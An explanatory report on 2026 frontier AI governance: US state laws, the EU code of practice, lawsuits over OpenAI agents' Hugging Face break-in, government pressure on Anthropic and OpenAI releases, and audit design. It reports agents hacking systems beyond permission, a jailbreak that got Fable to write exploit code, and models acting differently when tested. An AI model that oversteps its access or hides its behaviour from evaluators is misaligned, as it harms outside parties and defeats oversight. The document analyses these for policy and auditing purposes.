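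### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the final version closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same language on safety frameworks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

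Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. Legislators also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York still goes further than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state every two years and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. They will pay fees that fund the oversight.

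The most important difference between the New York and California laws is that New York's creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to write regulations under the act. The office could, for example, require extra reports after an incident without waiting for the legislature. California has no equivalent power for its law's main duties. The New York attorney general seeks the large penalties, while the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration. Private citizens can't sue under the New York act.

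By the end of June 2026, Illinois had become the third state to approve a frontier AI statute, SB 315. Like the California and New York laws, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, assess severe risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS notes that it also requires evaluation by an outside body, whereas California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used one. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, praises Illinois for "requiring independent verification of key disclosures" and urges other states to copy the same core elements. OpenAI would prefer one national law, and similar state laws are the next best option for a company that operates in every state.

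All three statutes depend on making companies publish information, and xAI's lawsuit over a different California law threatens that approach. That law, AB 2013, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argues that it violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and the Fifth by taking trade secrets, as Bahrad Sokhansanj explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI's appeal was pending in July 2026, according to S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

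In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say a broad ruling on appeal could undermine other disclosure laws even if xAI lost. SB 53 might be easier to defend, because preventing deaths is a stronger reason to compel speech than informing people about training data. But a risk assessment involves more opinion than a list of datasets, and courts are more suspicious of laws that make companies express opinions.

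### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union sets legal duties first and uses a negotiated code of practice to describe in detail how to meet them. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Developers and many others helped draft the code.

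A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until official European technical standards are ready. The Commission and the member states endorsed it for this purpose in August 2025. Only the official standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, so signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies. The benefit of signing is mainly practical. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers must show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

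Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

The act still applies to companies that stay out of the code, which is the main advantage of the European design over California's. If Google left the code, it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it would have to persuade the Commission that its new method worked. In California, a developer that removes a promise from its framework no longer has a legal duty to keep it.

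The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, that would be around $6 billion.

The Commission seems to have issued no fines by early December. A fine within four months would have been surprisingly fast, since the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence. It can also request documents without announcing it, so it may have been active even without public cases. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

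### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The first large cases over a frontier model's behaviour have relied mainly on older, more general laws. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. This is probably the case that Duball called a class action, although LASST sued on its own behalf.

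Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal argument in LASST's suit against OpenAI. California's computer-crime statute forbids entering a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing someone else to do so. A law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST argues that, together, these laws make OpenAI responsible for what its agents did.

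The January law removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove what the statute requires, and "knowingly" may be the hardest part to prove. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. LASST argues that employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It points out that OpenAI had disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and given them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also taken a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, shortly before the attack.

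LASST must also show that it suffered a loss itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. That could count, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes sue over staff time spent responding to an unfair business practice. The group wants a court order to prevent further break-ins and isn't asking for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, wasn't suing. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

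State officials were already investigating OpenAI. Fifteen states had demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California served it with a subpoena on 29 September, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the next day. Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

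The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled people by claiming to monitor its tests closely. OpenAI's late discovery of the attack helps the state's case because it suggests that the monitoring was poor, although the same fact helps OpenAI in LASST's case.

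Bonta wants an injunction, the return of profits and $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and 80 violations would cost it $200,000. If a court instead counted a million misled users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts before, making Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants by counting individual misleading communications. An injunction could matter more than the money, since a judge could order specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for contempt if it ignored them.

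*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI may have a point, but the state says the company disclosed too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A month earlier, OpenAI's public disclosure page had listed 19 cases, although one published case may combine several losses of control. If an attorney general with subpoena power struggles to learn what happened, ordinary monitoring of published frameworks will probably miss a lot.

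### When a fine outweighs the gain

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the probability that someone detects and proves the breach, *F* is the fine, and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer can gain $10 million by skipping a round of safety tests and releasing a model sooner, and the chance of detection is 20%.

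With California's maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $200,000. The developer comes out $9.8 million ahead on average, and would still be $9 million ahead if detection were certain. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That would have raised the expected fine to $2 million, still well below the gain. At a 20% chance of detection, a fixed fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter this breach, unless a court counted the breach as more than 50 separate violations at $1 million each.

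A fine of up to 3% of turnover, like the European one, gives a different result for each company:

| Yearly turnover | Maximum fine at 3% | Expected fine at 20% detection | More than the $10 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | $6 million | No |
| $5 billion | $150 million | $30 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $120 million | Yes |

A detection rate of 1.7% would be enough to deter the largest of these companies. The percentage fine doesn't deter the smallest one, because the gain is large compared with its turnover. But larger companies may also gain more from a breach. If the gain is always 1% of turnover, a 3% fine deters a company of any size only when the chance of detection is above one third.

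These figures assume that regulators impose the maximum fine, which they rarely do, and they leave out other costs. If proof of a breach would also cost the developer $60 million in lost business, California's $1 million fine would be enough after all, since 20% of $61 million is $12.2 million. Large business customers might well react that strongly to an official finding that a developer had broken its safety framework, but they are less likely to react to a late incident report.

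Large fines can also weaken the rules when companies write their own. A developer that could lose $600 million for breaking its framework would have its lawyers remove every promise it wasn't certain to keep. SB 53 would allow this, so California could raise its fines and end up with weaker frameworks. The European Union can threaten much larger fines with less of this risk, because developers can't remove the AI Act's duties by rewriting their frameworks. A state that wanted higher penalties would therefore do better to set some minimum duties in the statute first.

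## Voluntary schemes enforced by government pressure

Officials can also get a company to accept terms that no law requires if the company depends on the government for something else. Developers may decline the review in Executive Order 14409, and section 3(c) gives officials no authority to create a licensing requirement. Yet within four weeks of the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had each withheld a new model from most customers because officials had told or asked them to.

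### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

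The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify some software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have responded badly to a minor problem.

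The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Officials have often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

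The letter cited two legal authorities, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

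It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress.

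The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use a huge number of those answers to train its own model. But under the export rules, showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In addition, the regulation on military intelligence covers only particular countries, while the letter applied to Canadians and Britons too.

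On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let organisations listed in "Annex A" use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

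No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

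While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback. Sam Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder.

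Officials framed this as a request and don't appear to have cited any law. They also had no agreed procedure, because they didn't finish the review framework until August. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted the limit as the best route to a broad release, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reports that the public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, once the administration had approved. Lutnick was one of three senior officials involved in the approval, so OpenAI had a very recent example of what he could do to a developer.

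*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name the approved organisations or say what kinds of organisation they were. Anthropic described those with access to Mythos 5 only as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A company that didn't get early access can't tell whether officials rejected it, overlooked it or never received its name.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

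The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned after the June order that developers could come to feel obliged to take part in a voluntary review. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this had already happened. In his view, developers now needed the government's permission to release their best models, so the scheme was in effect a licensing system.

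Ball's main objection was that nobody knew what a licence required, including the officials who granted it. He expected them to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard they trusted. He doubted they could write a good one soon, because they had little experience with frontier AI and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

He thought the delays would do damage in three ways. Developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. They also need large numbers of real users to find out which safeguards work. And if only a few powerful organisations can use the best models, they gain an advantage the public can't easily see or challenge.

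Ball was too pessimistic about the refusals. Officials allowed both Fable and GPT-5.6 onto the market within three weeks, before they had finished the framework. But they didn't publish what had persuaded them, so the next developer had little guidance. Ball's future job at OpenAI gave him an interest in the outcome, though he also called the government's security concerns legitimate and criticised people who had played down the risks.

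The case for the government starts with those risks. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A serious hole in Fable's safeguards could have given that skill to a very large number of people. Amazon, which had reported the problem, had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since it was a major investor in Anthropic.

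Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private, one-off orders. The restrictions were temporary. Altman called the talks over GPT-5.6 a "collaborative back and forth". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent and fair process set by statute.

This is a good argument for a short emergency power. It is a weaker defence of the order against Anthropic, which took effect immediately for users everywhere and was prompted by a technique that apparently gave them nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic reports that CAISI, part of the same department, later judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department might have learned that sooner by asking its own testers before sending the letter. Urgency also doesn't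 explain why officials still hadn't published their criteria after the emergency was over.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already refused a government demand that year. The Department of War had used its model Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on those two. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough to kill without human control, and it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't anticipated.

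The department replied that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

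Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the official whose memo had called Anthropic "hostile" sent the company new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on the first statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied the company a hearing and exceeded the statute. The department's entire rationale was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that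 Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly build its own moral views into a future version.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation, made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Two judges found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk in its systems, and one dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court had earlier declined to pause the designation, giving more weight to the military's choice of technology during a war than to one company's financial losses, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems despite the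 August decision.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

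### Bargaining with a government that is also a customer

A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the court accepted in its August ruling that the Pentagon could do so. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions in 2026 alone. Most of the pressure therefore came from powers that a private customer doesn't have.

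The government's different roles also make it hard to keep negotiations separate. In April, Anthropic was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials while fighting the designation in court. By June it needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its newest models. When GPT-5.6 came out, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A developer in this position might give way on a safety term to protect a contract or a licence, and someone who read only the final agreement wouldn't know.

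In February, officials pressed Anthropic to remove two limits on how the military could use Claude, and in June they pressed for stronger safeguards on Fable. A safety standard that depends on such pressure can weaken as easily as strengthen when officials change their minds.

### The law on informal coercion

American courts sometimes treat an official request as an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One major distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission claimed only to give advice.

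In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. A New York insurance regulator had urged insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, and had allegedly offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it did. To distinguish coercion from persuasion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

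The San Francisco judge relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that Anthropic's dispute was only about a contract. But both Supreme Court cases protect speech, and courts haven't settled whether releasing a model, which OpenAI agreed to delay, counts as speech. A developer could instead challenge the delay under administrative law, but judges generally review only an agency's final decisions, and an informal request may not be one.

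Companies also have reason not to sue because they will need the same officials again. This may be why the companies under pressure left the lawsuits to others in both Supreme Court cases, to publishers in *Bantam Books* and to the NRA in *Vullo*. Likewise, a customer challenged the export order on Fable. Such outsiders often struggle to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about pressure on social media companies largely because the plaintiffs couldn't link officials' requests to the removal of their own posts.

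Lawsuits are also slow compared with the life of a frontier model. Anthropic won a temporary injunction against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after suing, which is very fast, and a judgment after 171 days. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so even if OpenAI had been certain to win, it would probably have lost more time by suing than by waiting. Anthropic had much more reason to sue in March, because the government had described its ban as permanent.

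### How to tell consent from compulsion

A company's statement that it agreed is weak evidence, since it may say so to avoid further trouble. The circumstances usually reveal more:

| What to look for | Suggests consent | Suggests compulsion | GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusals | Companies refused and suffered nothing | Officials punished a company that refused | Anthropic had refused the Pentagon, and the government had banned its products |
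| Other powers | The officials have no other hold on the company | They also control its licences or contracts | Lutnick had just shut down a competitor's models |
| Terms | The company could read them before agreeing | Officials work them out as they go | No published criteria |
| Exchange | The company gains something new | It gets back only what it already had | Approval for a release that no law prohibited |
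| Exit | The company can leave, or a fixed date ends the arrangement | Officials decide when it ends | OpenAI waited for approval |
| Private remarks | They match the public ones | They are less favourable | Altman called the talks collaborative in public but told staff the arrangement wasn't sustainable |

These signs suggest that OpenAI had little choice, although it may also have wanted extra time to test a model that was unusually good at hacking. The pressure on Anthropic was explicit, because the order against it threatened penalties. The Accord looks more voluntary, because Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of it without any reported consequence. It isn't clear, though, whether anyone asked them to sign.

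The review framework is harder to judge while its text is secret. Officials could make it more credibly voluntary by promising in writing that refusing won't affect a developer's contracts, licences or investigations. They could also publish the number of developers that decline, so outsiders could check whether officials kept the promise.

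## Auditing compliance

Statutes, contracts and official pressure all depend on someone finding out whether a developer complied. In an independent audit, an outside body examines whether a developer meets its requirements, judging it against stated criteria. The six companies that signed the Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, so they will soon have to decide what such an audit involves.

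### How an audit proceeds

Imagine a developer with a rule that no model gets internet access until two named safety officers have approved the results of a hacking test. An auditor checking that rule would work through seven steps:

1. **Criteria.** The auditor writes down what counts as compliance. Both approvals must come before the model's first connection, and the test must have used the same version of the model.
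2. **Scope.** The audit covers every model the developer ran between January and June, including those that only its own staff used.
3. **Access.** The developer provides the approvals, the test results and the network logs, and lets the auditor interview staff in private.
4. **Evidence.** The auditor compares the time of each approval with the first connection in the network log, and asks the officers whether they read the results before signing.
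5. **Finding.** Three of 40 models went online before the second approval. The developer can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides on the conclusion.
6. **Report.** The auditor sets out the criteria, the scope, the finding and anything the developer refused to show.
7. **Follow-up.** The developer installs a block that keeps a model offline until both officers approve. The auditor returns three months later to try to get past it.

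An audit can go wrong at any of these steps. If the scope had covered only models on public sale, for example, the auditor might have found nothing and written an accurate but misleading report.

### Models, controls and claims

People use the word "audit" for three different tasks:

| Task | What the examiner does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Sets the model dangerous tasks | What the model did under those conditions | Whether the company guards the model or acts on the result |
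| Checking controls | Compares the company's rules with its records and its staff's accounts | Whether procedures work as written | Whether the procedures are strong enough |
| Verifying a claim | Looks for evidence of one statement, such as a training compute figure | Whether the statement is true | Anything the company didn't claim |

CAISI's agreements with developers mainly cover model testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for combining all three tasks and examining the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and the models it uses only internally. They reason that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

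The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, according to Duball. The newspaper relied partly on company emails. An auditor could have found the same problem by reading those emails or interviewing staff, but not by giving the model more hacking tasks.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, outsiders test particular systems with limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. At level 4, auditors could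 rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so for now a company can only promise research towards one.

The levels are useful because two reports can both find "no serious problems" on the basis of very different evidence. But the people who designed the levels have an interest in more auditing. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes it, and several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers.

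### Assessments of developers so far

Outsiders have completed several assessments with non-public information, though each was narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit research group, published an assessment of whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving on its own, or by sabotaging its developer. METR concluded that this was unlikely, partly because GPT-5's chance of completing a software task fell to about 50% when the task would take a skilled person around two hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model, but METR had to take most of the answers on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication.

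That October, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage people's work. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR agreed with this conclusion but published its disagreements with parts of the argument. METR mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, so the review was closer to verifying a claim than to testing a model.

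In January 2025 the assessment firm Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. The certificate shows that Anthropic had a system for assigning responsibilities and assessing risks, but the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

METR and Redwood Research's analysis of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack examined the records in the most depth, but it investigated a failure that was already known. Brundage and colleagues also cite flaws that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. None of this work established whether a developer was following its safety rules across the whole company.

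### What a sample of records can show

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs. No auditor could read that many, so auditors usually check a random sample. If a share *r* of a company's decisions break a rule, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Suppose 5% of decisions break the rule. Each check then has a 95% chance of finding nothing, and 20 checks have a 0.95^20 chance, or about 36%, of all finding nothing. The auditor therefore finds at least one breach about 64% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the auditor needs 59 checks, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Rarer breaches need much larger samples:

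| Share of decisions that break the rule | Chance that 20 checks find a breach | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

If 59 checks find no breaches, the auditor can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 5%. But a company that made 10,000 such decisions could still have almost 500 breaches. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but a single unapproved release could be a disaster. For rare and serious breaches, an auditor would do better to search every record automatically and read whatever the search flags. The search can also fail, as OpenAI's automated grader did when it inconsistently flagged the download of hospital data.

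The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one breach in 20 checks falls from 64% to 40%. The organisation being audited also must not know in advance which items will be checked. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine and revised the paperwork for some of them.

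A larger sample doesn't help when nobody made a record. In the example of the 40 models, suppose one team had put a 41st online without asking anybody. An auditor could check every page in the file of approvals and never learn of it. The remedy is to start from a record that the team couldn't avoid creating, such as a network log or a bill for computing time, and look for the matching approval. Financial auditors do much the same when they start from deliveries and look for the invoices. If managers agreed on something in conversation without writing it down, the auditor has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

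Models can also behave differently when someone tests them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem" in an interview about audits. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A company could train a model to do something similar, or a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. METR found that GPT-5's reasoning sometimes included statements that the model was probably being tested.

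Repeating a test wouldn't expose a model that behaves differently when tested. American researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI auditors could similarly examine logs of a model's everyday work, but they would need access to private records, and the developer would have to protect its customers' privacy.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

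Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. This is quick, needs no new law and lets a company choose someone who understands its systems. But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

The best evidence on auditing compliance comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors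 for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a company's safety culture. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can behave much better under different terms.

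A government could copy the scheme by charging developers a fee and assigning auditors from an approved list. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified people. AVERI, for example, was raising money for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder. There is also a risk that officials who chose auditors directly could use them as another way to pressure developers. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if an audit misses something. But Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, and no insurer could cover the damage from an engineered pandemic.

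If companies keep paying their evaluators, they can at least accept limits on the relationship. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about evaluators who work inside a developer. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings. They also say developers shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

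The condition on other business could rule out some obvious candidates. The accounting firm PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to more than 470,000 staff. These firms have thousands of experienced auditors, but an unfavorable report on a developer could harm a product they sell or rely on.

Embedded evaluators can see an incident as it unfolds, but they may also come to share the assumptions of the developer's staff. Brundage and colleagues value outsiders partly because they can resist this kind of groupthink. To counter it, the signatories propose that developers embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will give meaningful oversight. That will depend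 on what the evaluators may publish without Anthropic's approval.

### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

American financial auditors once regulated themselves, with large firms reviewing one another's work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. A month later, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival firm, had reviewed Andersen's quality controls and found that they met professional standards.

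Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, gave the hiring decision to independent directors and made lead audit partners rotate after five years.

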